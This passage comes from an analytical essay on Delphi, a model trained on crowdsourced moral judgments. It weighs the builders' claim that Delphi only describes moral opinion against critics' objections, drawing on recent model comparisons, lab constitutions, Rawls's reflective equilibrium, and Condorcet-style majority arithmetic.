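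The most detailed comparison of models with people is in *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They tested six models: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. For each short story, a model had to pick out the morally relevant features, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and name any further information that would help. Ordinary people answered the same questions. About 590 other people then compared pairs of answers without a scale of right and wrong verdicts.

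From these comparisons the researchers estimated a strength β for each system, with ordinary people set at 0. The chance that assessors prefer system i to system j is

1 / (1 + exp(−(βᵢ − βⱼ))).

The first experiment used 12 stories from published research, some from Moral Stories, which is also part of Norm Bank. No model did significantly worse than people on any question, and several did better. GPT-4o had the largest advantage in picking out relevant features, with β = 0.33, meaning assessors would prefer its answer about 58% of the time.

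In the second experiment, the researchers used 12 unpublished stories, took out morally loaded wording and left in irrelevant detail. Three of the models now did significantly worse than ordinary people at finding what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, at β = −0.35, or about 41%. The other three did about as well as people. The reversal, which Kilov and colleagues call striking, affected only half the models, and mainly in noticing and weighing features. No system differed significantly from people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion.

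Professional philosophers also took part in the second experiment, but assessors did not rate their answers significantly higher than those of ordinary people. Perhaps philosophers are no better at everyday dilemmas, or perhaps lay assessors do not reward what philosophers do well. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The human scores also overstate typical human performance, because the researchers entered only the best human answer to each story. The model scores, however, may understate what current models can do, since all six models date from 2024 or early 2025 and laboratories have since released much stronger ones.

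The first experiment poses a problem for the Delphi argument because, as far as outsiders know, none of these models got its moral ability from a collection of verdicts like Delphi's, yet all of them did at least as well as people on the kind of neatly prepared case that Delphi learned from. The second experiment poses a different problem. A line such as "killing a bear to save a child" contains nothing irrelevant, because whoever wrote it had already decided what matters, so training on such lines gives a model little practice in picking out the relevant details.

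Kilov and colleagues also criticize Delphi by name. They compare it to a system that perfectly predicts people's answers to mathematics questions, including common mistakes, and they would not call such a system good at mathematics. The comparison is fair if the goal is moral reasoning, but less fair to the journal article, where the builders say they set out to predict people's judgments.

Other researchers have also moved away from testing verdicts alone. Hota and Jokinen, in *Conscience conflict?*, object that existing benchmarks mostly ask whether something is okay. They use six dilemmas in which a model must choose one of three incompatible decisions and justify it. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview of the field, describes a test of seven models on more than 10,000 dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole?", one of the forums behind Norm Bank, keeping the full, untidy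 stories. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants read justifications for moral and other choices and guessed whether a person or a language model had written them. They were right more often than chance but less than 75% of the time.

Low scores still call for caution, as GPT-3's 60.2% did. RIET Lab tested whether twelve frontier models could apply a moral principle to a case. The models scored poorly, but follow-up experiments suggested that much of the shortfall came from the required output format and the task's framing.

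### Constitutions and model specifications

Laboratories now write down how their models should behave and use the text in training. This makes the moral training explicit in a way that Delphi's was not, because anyone can read the principles.

Anthropic introduced one such method in 2022 under the name Constitutional AI. A model answers a request, criticizes its own answer against a written principle and rewrites it, and the developers train the model on the rewritten answers. In a later stage, a model compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and the developers use its preferences as the training signal. The method still uses labels, but a model produces them from the principles, whereas Delphi's came from crowdworkers. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 is a long document that mostly explains values and the reasons for them. It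 relies on the model's judgment in most situations and adds a short list of things Claude must never do.

OpenAI's Model Spec, published since 2024, sets out whose instructions take priority when they conflict and illustrates many of its rules with good and bad sample replies. In a method OpenAI calls deliberative alignment, developers train a model to recall the relevant parts of written safety rules and reason about them before it answers.

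These documents support the builders' general claim. The leading laboratories evidently do not think that web text alone will give a model acceptable values, and they work hard to shape those values deliberately. But they have largely replaced the builders' method. Delphi's builders collected verdicts and hoped the model would find the pattern, while the laboratories state what they want and produce training examples to fit. Critics can object to a sentence in a constitution and the laboratory can change it, whereas with Norm Bank, a critic who disliked a verdict could only ask for more data.

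A reader of the constitution knows what Anthropic wants Claude to do but has to test Claude to learn whether it does, because Claude's parameters are as hard to interpret as Delphi's. The constitution helps testers because they can compare Claude's behavior with the same published standard that the developers used in training. Delphi had no such text, so its builders tested it mostly against crowdworkers' judgments and, in one test, against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

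The newer methods also depend on an understanding of moral words that the builders thought models lacked. A model cannot criticize its own answer as cruel or dishonest without a good idea of what those words mean, and it gets most of that idea from ordinary text. T5-11B probably could not have criticized its own answers this way in 2021, so a large set of labeled verdicts was a sensible choice for the model the builders had. Finding out whether verdicts still add anything would require training one copy of a current model on them and another on a constitution, then testing both on cases drawn from neither.

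## Describing moral opinion or telling people what is right

Delphi's builders have always claimed only to report what people think about right and wrong. A laboratory that writes a constitution for its model goes further and openly states how the model ought to behave. If the builders' claim holds, much of the criticism is misplaced, because they are no more to blame for the opinions Delphi reports than a pollster is for the opinions in a poll.

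The builders also had a principled reason to want the distinction between describing moral opinion and telling people what is right to hold. In 2022 Jiang and colleagues wrote that society has not agreed on general moral principles, and that scientists alone should not choose them for everyone else. A system that only described moral opinion would not require scientists to make that choice.

### Two meanings of "normative"

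Jiang and colleagues explain the distinction with two sentences, "people think abandoning babies is bad" and "abandoning babies is bad". A survey could check the first but could not settle the second. In a society that accepted leaving unwanted infants to die, the first sentence would be false, but most readers would still say that abandoning them was bad.

They add that the word "normative" causes confusion. Philosophers use it to mean "prescriptive", but social scientists use it to describe what most people in a population do. Keeping one's baby is normative in the social scientists' sense because most parents do it. Smoking in enclosed spaces was once normative too in much of the world, although it harmed people.

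Both sides accept that Delphi picks up the dominant judgments in its data, which makes it normative as social scientists use the word. The builders deny Talat and colleagues' claim that it is also normative in the philosophical sense.

The builders had drawn the line differently in 2021. *Delphi* defined descriptive ethics as the study of people's judgments about concrete situations, and prescriptive ethics as the study of abstract axioms such as "thou shalt not kill". But that is a distinction between particular and general statements, not between describing and prescribing. "You shouldn't kill this bear" is about one animal and still prescribes, while "most people accept a rule against killing" is general and only describes. The 2022 paper has traces of the older definition, since it calls prescriptive statements "top-down". That definition probably caused some of the trouble. The builders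 could show that Delphi had learned bottom-up, from many concrete cases, and they seem to have concluded that its answers were descriptive, although a system can learn entirely from examples and still tell people what to do.

### The argument that predictive models prescribe

Talat and colleagues argue as follows:

1. A moral judgment ranks actions or states of the world as better or worse, and so says how things ought to be.
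2. Delphi puts out moral judgments, including judgments on new situations.
3. Delphi therefore prescribes, whatever its builders intend.

They allow that Norm Bank itself might be useful for describing a population's moral views. In that case, they write, the builders should justify it as a new method of social research, by comparing it with surveys, ethnographies and behavioral experiments. An ethics board might also have to review the work, because asking people for their opinions can count as research on human subjects. (The builders report in the journal article that their board exempted their annotation study from full review because the risk to participants was minimal.)

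Talat and colleagues also think that the builders' language shows a prescriptive aim. The 2021 paper called Norm Bank a "moral textbook" for "teaching machines", and the critics reply that descriptive models need no textbooks and make no decisions. The earlier version of their critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics*, also cites as evidence the builders' four stages for any machine ethics system (learn, perceive, analyze, judge), which end with judging what action to take. It also cites the 2021 paper's tables of sample answers, where bold type marks the answers that three of the builders thought "approximately correct". One of the answers in bold is "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee while pregnant, although medical researchers disagree about moderate amounts and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists permits them.

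The coffee example shows how unclear the standard was. If "correct" meant that most people would agree, the builders may have been right, and the medical evidence is irrelevant. If it meant that pregnant women should not drink coffee, the builders were giving health advice.

The point about textbooks and teaching is weaker. Researchers in the field commonly speak of teaching a model, as Talat and colleagues concede, and one could teach a model what the ancient Romans thought about slavery without recommending slavery. Other phrases are harder to read as only describing opinion. *Delphi* described the textbook as a store of "declarative knowledge of what is right and wrong", which is different from knowledge of what people believe. According to Carnegie Council, the public demo was also initially billed as a "moral machine". The journal article describes Delphi more carefully but still refers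 to the textbook and to teaching.

The argument's conclusion is supposed to hold whatever Delphi's builders intended, so we cannot use evidence about their aims to judge whether the argument works. The doubtful step is the claim that Delphi outputs moral judgments. A model can predict a moral judgment without making one, just as a person can predict that a jury will convict without convicting anybody.

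### The World Values Survey comparison

The builders' reply of 2022 makes use of this gap. Jiang and colleagues first describe the worry, which is that a system that gathers dominant opinions could lock people into them. They then answer it:

- One can report common moral beliefs without intending to influence anyone's beliefs and without causing such an influence.
- The World Values Survey does this. Since 1981 it has asked thousands of people for their moral views and published the dominant answers by country or region. The social scientists who run it would likely insist that they do not endorse those answers.
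- Delphi's outputs "can be interpreted in a similar way".
- To claim that everyone should follow the dominant opinion, one would need additional arguments. The builders offer none, and they do not endorse the prescriptive use of Delphi for human decisions.
- People tend to read intentions into text from a machine, so the builders warn users that the outputs are for research only. They recognize that someone could turn such a system into a moral authority, and they support regulation against that.

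The reply succeeds against the critics' broadest claim, that providing ethical judgments is normative "regardless of context", because someone reporting survey results can write the word "wrong" many times without condemning anything.

It is less convincing about influence. The same paper cites the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's finding that people are more likely to say one should avoid an action if they believe most people try to avoid it. Even a neutral report of what others do or think may therefore shift opinion, and only experiments could show how far Delphi's verdicts do so. But this would not make the survey prescriptive, because a report can influence its readers without telling them what to do. The critics are therefore too quick to treat reinforcing norms and being normative as the same thing.

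As for the content of Delphi's output, the reply says only that one *can* interpret the answers as survey results. The World Values Survey asks people each question and reports their country and the share who hold each view. Delphi's answer gives neither the population nor the share, and often nobody has been asked about the case. The main text of the journal article does not repeat the comparison.

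### One situation in four forms

Suppose a parent wants to read a teenager's messages in secret, and a system trained on moral judgments responds in one of four ways.

| Output | What would show it to be mistaken | Can someone who approves of the act accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| "73% of respondents say it is wrong" (an invented figure) | A recount of the answers | Yes |
| "Most people would say it is wrong" | A survey in which most people say otherwise | Yes |
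| "It's wrong" | A good moral argument that the act is acceptable | No |
| A software agent refuses to copy the messages because the act's score is negative | A good moral argument for copying them | No |

The 73% figure simply describes opinion. "Most people would say it is wrong" is riskier, because it may be a guess about people who never considered the case, and it doesn't show whether the majority is 51% or 99%. But it is still a claim about opinion, so a parent who thinks the secret reading is justified can accept the claim and still go ahead with the reading.

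The answer "it's wrong" goes beyond describing opinion, because it doesn't mention the people who hold that opinion. A parent who approves of the reading has to disagree with it. Of the builders' own pair of examples, it resembles "abandoning babies is bad". Delphi normally answers in this form. Some of its answers are more plainly prescriptive, because the builders trained it on phrases of permission and obligation, such as "you are not allowed to smoke on a flight", and on questions that begin "should I", which nobody asks an opinion survey like the World Values Survey.

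Context can turn such a sentence back into a report. In a table column headed "majority opinion", for example, "wrong" describes what most people think. The disclaimer that Talat and colleagues quote from the demo did not provide this context, though the builders might say that their disclaimers do. It warned against using the outputs as advice for humans but did not identify whose opinion they reported. The builders could have avoided most of this dispute by having Delphi begin its answers with "most US crowdworkers would say".

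The yes/no mode mixes the two kinds of statement in a single answer. Jiang and colleagues define its label descriptively, as whether "general society" agrees with the user's statement, but the accompanying text is often a direct assertion, such as "no, women can".

When the agent refuses, there is no sentence left to reinterpret. Its negative score may still be an accurate prediction of what people would say. The prescription is in the rule that tells the agent to refuse when the score is negative, and a developer wrote that rule. The builders wrote a similar one in an experiment with GPT-2, a language model that they used to write short stories. GPT-2 proposed five possible next sentences, and Delphi rated the story with each of them added. The program then favored the sentence with the highest value of

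score = (rating as morally positive) − (rating as morally negative).

A survey organization that edited stories to suit its respondents would be doing more than reporting their views. The experiment is harmless, but it uses Delphi's predictions as a standard for what a story ought to contain. The builders had said that using predictions this way needs additional arguments, but they gave none.

### The builders' own standards

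Jiang and colleagues admit that their approach is not purely descriptive either. They write that they use prescriptive standards to evaluate what Delphi has learned, and name two: the majority vote of crowdworkers, which supplies the right answers in their test set, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

Delphi's builders concede too much about the majority vote. If the aim is to predict what most people would say, then what most people say is the right answer, and using it involves no moral commitment.

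To test Delphi for bias, its builders combined 38 statements of human rights with the names of 213 groups to get sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every disagreement as evidence of bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the sentences. When the builders added "should" ("poor people should have the right to own property"), it disagreed with 0.2%. They suggest that Delphi tends to judge the plain sentences by how the world is, and the sentences with "should" by how people would like it to be.

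On a descriptive reading, some of these disagreements may not be errors. If many people look down on the homeless, a model that predicts a low regard for their rights could be reporting opinion accurately. The builders treated such predictions as a fault and retrained the model to reduce them. That was reasonable, but the reason is that homeless people have these rights regardless of what anyone thinks.

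The builders defend their choice with the extreme example of slavery. The Declaration prohibits it and so excludes the opinions of people who support it. They argue that some exclusion is unavoidable because nobody can represent every viewpoint at once. That is true of a system that gives one verdict per question, but a survey can list a 2% minority next to the majority. The World Values Survey comparison therefore fits Delphi least well where people disagree, which is where a description of moral opinion would be most informative.

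The builders also made some moral decisions while compiling the data. They write that Norm Bank uses the crowdworkers' judgments unchanged, but this is not quite accurate for the Social Bias Inference Corpus. Its crowdworkers had labeled social media posts as offensive or lewd. The builders converted both labels into the class "bad" and drew the accompanying phrases from a handmade list. The builders themselves thus decided that it is morally bad to say something lewd. These items make up less than 2% of Norm Bank, so they have little effect on the dataset as a whole.

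Jiang and colleagues call their aims "primarily descriptive", with allowances for countering social bias. That is a fair account of what they did, but because the two aims are mixed, a user who reads "it's wrong" cannot tell whether the answer reflects what people said or what the builders thought people should have said.

### Whether a description can guide a machine

The builders' first defense was that machines already make decisions with moral weight and need some means of making them well. A description of opinion does not supply this by itself. To get from Delphi's output to a machine's conduct, one has to reason roughly like this:

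1. People judge this action to be wrong.
2. A machine should not do what people judge to be wrong.
3. This machine should therefore not do it.

Delphi can only state what people judge to be right or wrong. A rule about what machines should do is prescriptive, and Jiang and colleagues write that they are not trying to say how people "(or machines)" ought to act. The two defenses are therefore in tension, because the more strictly Delphi only describes, the less it does to make a résumé screener or a chatbot behave well.

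One could defend the missing rule without claiming that the majority is always right. Most of Norm Bank concerns everyday conduct, such as running a blender at 5am, and a machine that operates among people should usually respect their expectations there. The rule is much harder to defend when the majority is prejudiced. If most people in the training data had thought it fair to pass over women because they tend to take parental leave, a perfectly accurate Delphi would have judged it fair for a screener to do so.

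In *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, Olson (2022) argues that a system that learns only from other people's judgments, as Delphi does, depends on luck, because it ends up with true moral beliefs only if its data happened to contain them. Olson says such a system cannot separate what a population thinks should be done from what the system itself should believe. His example is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up abuse from Twitter users within a day of its release in 2016. A chatbot with some moral principles of its own could have recorded a user's hateful remark as evidence of what that user believed, but rejected it as a guide to what to say.

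Olson proposes a test for this, adapted from questionnaires that psychologists use to study how children tell moral rules from conventions:

1. Train the system on ordinary cases with correct verdicts.
2. Train it again on the same cases with the verdicts reversed, and add false exceptions, such as permission to harm people in a coffee shop.
3. Ask it again which actions are permissible.

A good system should change its verdicts about conventions, such as what to wear to a meeting, but continue to reject harming people. Olson expects any system without a prescriptive basis to fail by adopting the reversed verdicts.

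For a descriptive model, however, adopting them would be correct, because an accurate report of opinion has to include whatever the data show people now approve of. No system can both pass Olson's test and faithfully record whatever people say, so developers who want a machine to resist bad data have to give up the claim that it only describes moral opinion.

They then have to decide where the principles come from. Olson acknowledges the objection that built-in principles are just the opinions of whoever built them in, and hopes that very abstract principles, such as the worth of a human being, will depend less on any one society. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because people who accept the same abstract principle often disagree about what it requires, but stating the principles at least lets critics see the prescriptive part of the system. By 2025 the builders had moved some way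 toward this position. In the journal article, Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as the descriptive half of a system whose other half consists of stated principles. They can then defend Delphi, but not the whole system, by saying that it only describes moral opinion.

One job in the builders' argument is alerting a human supervisor, which a purely descriptive model could do without further principles of its own. If the model reports that most people would object to a planned action, the supervisor still makes the moral decision. To be useful, the report should also include how divided people are, because a supervisor will treat 55% disapproval differently from 95%. The builders did not design Delphi to provide this information, and in 2022 they listed "distributional moral opinions" among the open questions for later research.

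## Learning morality from many people's judgments

A system that only describes moral opinions has to learn from the people who hold them. Delphi's builders also gave philosophical reasons for learning morality from many people's judgments, which would matter even to someone who wanted more than a description. They did not cite the American political philosopher John Rawls at first, but later came to rely on him.

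### Two reasons for starting from cases

In 2022 Jiang and colleagues defended learning from people's judgments partly on the grounds that people can follow abstract directives, while AI, "at least in its current form, cannot". They compared top-down ethics to "good old-fashioned AI", the early research program in which programmers tried to write out the rules of intelligence in logic. Those systems worked badly across the variety of real situations, and AI improved faster once researchers used learning algorithms to find patterns in many examples.

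The 2021 paper *Delphi* contains an earlier form of this argument. The builders started with Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human, and asked how a machine could tell which of its actions would cause harm. Oren Etzioni, a co-author, had written about this problem with Daniel Weld in 1994. Even "thou shalt not kill" needs exceptions for self-defense and killing mosquitoes, and a machine could not learn from any short list of axioms that it is rude to interrupt a meeting.

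The builders' other reason was that scientists should not impose their own values on everyone else. In 2022 they argued that writing principles into a machine would force scientists to do so. In their 2025 journal article, Jiang and colleagues made only the comparative claim that learning from cases lets researchers "minimize the role of their own value commitments", and they acknowledged that they had inevitably made some value-laden choices.

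The builders included the Social Bias Inference Corpus because they wanted Delphi to reject racism and sexism, a moral aim of their own. They also chose to give every crowdworker's judgment the same weight, which is a moral principle of a kind. Still, they probably made fewer moral decisions than they would have by writing a list of rules, so the softer claim is easier to defend. But their decisions are harder to find than written rules because they are scattered across five datasets and the procedures for converting them.

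The claim about machines was reasonable for T5-11B, but it is weaker now that laboratories train models on long written standards and expect the models to apply them. By 2025 the builders had already softened it, writing that applying abstract rules is "challenging" for AI in complex situations, where principles may conflict with no conclusive way to resolve them. This is true of people too. Someone who accepts both "it's wrong to lie" and "it's wrong to hurt your loved ones" still has to decide what to tell a loved one. How well current models handle such conflicts remains an open question, because the builders' comparison with GPT-4 measured how well it predicted crowdworkers' labels rather than how well it applied a principle.

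Early AI programmers had to define every term in logic, whereas current models can work from a principle in plain English because they have learned its words from examples of ordinary text. The comparison with early AI is therefore a good argument for learning language from examples, but a much weaker one for learning morality from verdicts. The worry about scientists imposing their values does not depend on the state of the technology, so the case for learning morality this way now rests mainly on that worry.

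### When Rawls entered the argument

In 2021 the builders defended their approach by appealing to descriptive ethics. They defined commonsense morality as the criteria and principles to which most people instinctively agree, citing the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid. The reference list of *Delphi* does not include Rawls, but he is prominent from the opening figure onward in the 2022 version, the first with the philosopher Regina Rini as a co-author.

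In that version, Jiang and colleagues write that Rawls's theory motivated how they gathered their data. They seem to have found this justification afterwards, since Norm Bank already had the same 1,670,620 items in 2021. Elsewhere in the paper they say that Rawls "foreshadowed" Delphi, which seems more accurate. The justification could still be sound, but that depends on how closely Delphi resembles what Rawls proposed.

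### Rawls's procedure of 1951

Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, asked whether there is a reasonable method for deciding which interests should prevail when people's interests conflict. He took inductive logic, the study of how evidence supports conclusions, as his model. Logicians look at the inferences that sensible people accept and try to find the rules behind them. Rawls proposed doing the same for moral decisions:

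1. Identify a class of competent judges.
2. Collect their considered judgments about cases.
3. Find a set of principles that would lead anyone who applied them intelligently to the same judgments, case by case. Rawls called this an "explication".
4. Test whether the principles are reasonable.

Competent judges need only normal intelligence, but they have to know how the world ordinarily works and the facts of the case. They look for reasons on both sides, stay open to changing their minds and try to allow for their own prejudices. They also have to be able to imagine each of the conflicting interests as if it were their own. Rawls refused to define competence by the opinions a person holds, because the procedure would then assume its own results. He considered it a mark of ideology to define competence by race or class, and refused to do that too.

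The principles have to be in ordinary language, and there should be few of them, because a separate principle for each case would add nothing. Rawls then tests them in four ways. They should fit the considered judgments. Competent judges should come to accept them after criticism and open discussion. They should help settle disputed questions, such as the justification of punishment. Finally, they should sometimes prevail when they conflict with a considered judgment. For example, people often blame others for character traits that those people could not have changed. When someone points out that this breaks a rule they accept, many withdraw the blame and keep the rule.

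Rawls offered seven principles of justice as a first attempt and applied some of them to the Inquisition. One forbids sacrificing a person's claim to protect someone else's unless there is good evidence that the two claims conflict. The Inquisition held that heretics endangered other people's salvation. It had no evidence for this that met the standards of inductive logic, so by this principle it acted unjustly.

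### Crowdworkers as Rawls's judges

Jiang and colleagues summarize Rawls's procedure as presenting moral situations to various people and looking for common patterns in their answers, and they call it "crowdsourcing" in a figure caption. Their summary leaves out most of Rawls's conditions, and the judgments in Norm Bank don't meet several of those he set for a considered judgment.

| Rawls's condition | Judgments in Norm Bank |
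|---|---|
| The judge will not suffer for the judgment | Met |
| The judge does not stand to gain from it | Met, since crowdworkers had no stake in the cases |
| The case is a real conflict of interests, not a hypothetical one | Partly met: many situations come from real posts, but crowdworkers invented others |
| The judge has looked into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a chance to be heard | Not met: a crowdworker typically saw a sentence or two |
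| The judge feels certain | Unknown: the labels do not record it |
| Competent judges give the same judgment on similar cases at other times | Likely for the ETHICS scenarios, about 1% of the items, whose makers avoided divisive cases; unclear for most others |
| The judge did not reach it by deliberately applying a moral principle | Not met for Moral Stories |

The Moral Stories items, almost 9% of Norm Bank, fail the last condition because a norm determined each verdict before anyone considered the case. A crowdworker received a norm and wrote one action that followed it and another that broke it. Delphi's builders then labeled the first good and the second bad. Rawls excluded such judgments because a principle can't be fairly tested against judgments derived from it.

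The builders also did not select people for the qualities of a competent judge. In the journal article, Jiang and colleagues mention that critics have questioned the competence of the judges in such studies. They answer that these studies still describe patterns of moral judgment reliably, and they cite findings that people's philosophical intuitions are surprisingly stable across demographic groups. This is a good answer if the goal is to describe opinion, which requires typical people rather than especially fair-minded ones. But Rawls wanted competent judges because he thought they were more likely to be right, and intuitions can be stable across groups and still be wrong.

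A larger departure is that Delphi has no explication. It goes from old judgments to new verdicts without any principles that an ordinary person could read. Judges therefore have no principles to debate or to check a doubtful verdict against. Delphi collects judgments on a scale nobody could have attempted in 1951, and it predicts new ones, but it lacks the part of the procedure that was meant to justify moral principles.

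### Reflective equilibrium

According to Jiang and colleagues, Rawls foresaw that judgments gathered from many people would reflect those people's prejudices, and he amended his method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) so that principles of justice could correct the judgments. The change was less abrupt than this suggests, since his 1951 essay already let a principle overrule a judgment. In the book, he mainly added that judgments could also correct principles.

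In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) imagines people choosing the principles of their society without knowing whether they will be rich or poor in it. The builders' favorite phrase from the book, "work from both ends", describes how he sets up this imaginary choice. He starts with conditions that most people would accept as fair and sees which principles follow. If any of those principles clash with firm convictions, such as that racial discrimination is unjust, he can change the conditions or revise the convictions. He goes back and forth until principles and judgments agree, a state he calls reflective equilibrium.

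Parts of the book suit Delphi well. Rawls compares the sense of justice to a native speaker's sense of grammar, which goes far beyond the rules the speaker could state, and he thought a full account of the sense of justice might eventually need fairly sophisticated mathematics. A model that learns from examples is a natural tool for studying such a skill. But Rawls also writes that, for the purposes of the book, only the views of the reader and the author count, and that other people's opinions serve "only to clear our own heads". This is very different from crowdsourcing. A person reaches reflective equilibrium by thinking, and averaging many quick answers does not produce it.

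The builders' division between cases at the bottom and principles at the top is also too simple. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, people have considered judgments at every level of generality, including judgments about first principles. Someone may be more certain that all people have equal worth than of any verdict about a particular tenant or job applicant. The method therefore allows starting with cases but does not require it.

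Rawls distinguished two versions of reflective equilibrium, which philosophers now call "narrow" and "wide". In the narrow version, a person smooths out the irregularities in their existing views. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* likens this to writing a grammar for one speaker. In the wide version, the person considers rival moral theories and the arguments for them, and may come to hold quite different views. Rawls thought moral philosophy needed the wide version. In 1979 Norman Daniels gave the standard account of it, in which a person seeks a fit among considered judgments, moral principles and background theories, for instance about human nature or how societies work.

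A landlord might believe in equal treatment but think it acceptable to turn away Roma families. He could reach a narrow equilibrium by adding an exception to his principle for groups he expects to cause trouble. To reach a wide one, he would have to consider whether Roma tenants really cause more trouble than others, what social scientists know about how such beliefs spread, and why many moral theories reject judging individuals by their group. His exception would probably not survive this scrutiny. Norm Bank could contain his verdict, but Delphi has no procedure for examining it this way.

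### The ox, the marbles and the majority

Talat and colleagues call it a category error to treat morality like the weight of an ox, which a crowd can guess and anyone can check. They use prejudice against Roma people to show why averaging moral judgments fails. Anti-Roma views are common in much of Europe, they note, and in some areas most people hold them. A model trained on those people's judgments could learn that discrimination against Roma is acceptable. They also quote John Stuart Mill's remark that the universal belief of one age can look absurd to the next, and mention past justifications of slavery.

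Jiang and colleagues compare pooling moral judgments to guessing the number of marbles in a jar. One person's guess may be far off, but the average of many guesses tends to be closer. In the same way, many moral judgments taken together "may converge on objective moral truth". They offer this argument to moral realists, who think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. Anti-realists, who deny this, can treat the collected judgments as a first approximation of the raw material from which people construct morality. Delphi's builders take no side and think the method is useful either way.

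A jar of marbles is the same kind of thing as an ox, so the reply repeats the analogy that the critics reject without defending it. Whether the analogy holds depends on the errors people make, and some arithmetic shows how much. Suppose that n people (an odd number) judge a case independently and that each has probability p of being right. The probability that the majority is right is

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, taken over every k greater than n/2,

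where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. The Marquis de Condorcet published the underlying result in 1785.

| Chance that each judge is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 25% | 2% |

Adding more judges makes a majority verdict more reliable if each judge is right 60% of the time, but less reliable if each is right 40% of the time. If a prejudice leaves each person with a 40% chance of seeing that it is wrong to turn away a Roma family, a majority of 101 people will almost always reach the wrong verdict, and adding more people will make that error even more likely.

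The expected split is about 61 to 40 in both cases, but the larger group is right in one and wrong in the other, so nobody can tell from the votes alone which case applies. Somebody can check the answer about marbles by emptying the jar and counting. Moral questions can't be checked this way, so a realist who relies on the majority needs some other reason to think that people are better than chance on the question at hand.

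A good average record does not guarantee a reliable majority either. Suppose judges are right 70% of the time on four-fifths of questions but only 20% of the time on the remaining fifth, which concern a group they despise. Each judge is right 60% of the time overall. A majority of 101 such judges is right on about 80% of questions, rather than the 98% expected if they were right 60% of the time on every question, and nearly all its mistakes concern the despised group. Rawls's claim was narrower than the builders' reply. He expected individual leanings to cancel out across many people and cases, but he added the test that lets principles overrule judgments partly because even competent judges can share a confusion.

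Jiang and colleagues concede the main point of the Roma example when they write, in the same paper, that a model trained on crowdsourced morality is susceptible to "systemic, shared prejudices". The marble jar analogy holds only for idiosyncratic errors, and they should have said so.

Their neutrality about moral truth also helps less than they suggest. If there are moral truths, the method needs judges who are right more often than chance. If people construct morality, there may be no independent answer for the majority to get wrong, but then the prejudice is part of what morality is constructed from, and one needs a reason to leave it out. It is easy to stay neutral when surveying people's moral opinions, since a survey is useful on either view, but harder when the method is supposed to improve on those opinions.

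The builders had not always been neutral. In 2021 they treated morality as "socially constructed expectations" and wrote that relying on a universal set of moral precepts was neither reasonable nor tenable. The main text of the journal article does not include the marble jar or the discussion of realism. In it, Jiang and colleagues cite evidence that the world's moral systems have similarities, and they hope that it may be possible to teach "moral universals" to AI. Wide agreement would make a description of common morality more useful, but Mill's remark applies to universal beliefs too.

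Talat and colleagues also argue that deriving a standard from existing judgments amounts to "populism without democracy", because it appeals to the majority without letting anyone take part in a debate. The marble jar example does not address this objection. Rawls's essay is closer to the critics here than to Delphi, because he wanted everyone concerned in a case to have a chance to state their side, and judges to weigh the principles in open discussion.

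### Judgments that contradict each other

Delphi's builders had presented the diversity of Norm Bank's judgments as a strength. Talat and colleagues replied that diversity is expected in a description of people's judgments, but that a standard of conduct cannot contain contradictory ones. They wrote that praising diversity in the data for such a standard is close to saying that an ideal ethical model should contradict itself.

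Jiang and colleagues call this "philosophically mistaken". Philosophers can start from inconsistent judgments, though the principles they end with must be consistent. They cite moral realists, some of whom follow natural science, where measurements often disagree and researchers resolve the conflicts with better samples or better theory. They also cite constructivists, who examine the logic of moral claims and try to extract the most fundamental principles from conflicting intuitions. Both approaches lead to something like wide reflective equilibrium, which is meant to reconcile conflicting judgments.

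On the point of principle the builders are right. If contradictory starting points ruled out a consistent ethics, nobody could have one, since hardly anyone's moral intuitions are consistent. But they add a concession, that Delphi does not resolve inconsistencies "in exactly the way these theories require". That is an understatement, because the training procedure settles disagreements by counting. Suppose 60 people judge an act wrong and 40 judge it okay. Training pushes the model toward the probability p of "wrong" that minimizes

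−60 log p − 40 log(1 − p),

which is p = 0.6. If the model then gives its most probable answer, it answers "it's wrong". Nobody has given a reason, and nobody has changed their mind.

Counting people's judgments can even produce contradictions when each person is consistent. Suppose three people consider a white lie told to spare a friend's feelings.

| | Is it a lie? | Is every lie wrong? | Is this act wrong? |
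|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's three answers are inconsistent even though each person's are consistent, a problem philosophers call the discursive dilemma. It supports a more careful version of the critics' objection, in which the trouble comes from combining judgments one question at a time rather than from their diversity. More data would not fix this, because somebody has to consider the answers together and decide which one to give up, as people do when they seek reflective equilibrium.

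Many of Delphi's actual contradictions look like simple failures to understand language and numbers, rather than results of disagreement among crowdworkers. *Delphi* reports that the model called running a blender okay "in the morning" and "in the afternoon", but rude at 11am and at 3pm. It gave stealing money out of boredom a negative class label but the phrase "it's okay". The 2022 version of the model called torturing a cat in secret "cruel", but okay if others don't see it. Crowdworkers are unlikely to have disagreed about any of these cases, and the contradictions would probably have occurred even if all the judgments in Norm Bank had been consistent.

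By 2025 the builders described their achievement more precisely. Jiang and colleagues write that Delphi "does not complete both ends of reflective equilibrium" and call it a foundation for work that would. They took the first steps toward the other end with Delphi+, for which they chose added training data with social justice in mind, and then with Delphi-Hybrid, which checks Delphi's verdicts against stated moral rules.

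## Correcting learned judgments with principles

Delphi's builders hoped that stated principles could correct the prejudices a model learns from crowdworkers. In 2022 Jiang and colleagues still listed how to add such principles as an open question. By 2025 they had two demonstrations, Delphi+ and Delphi-Hybrid, but "correct" is much too strong a word for what the principles do in either.

### The human rights test

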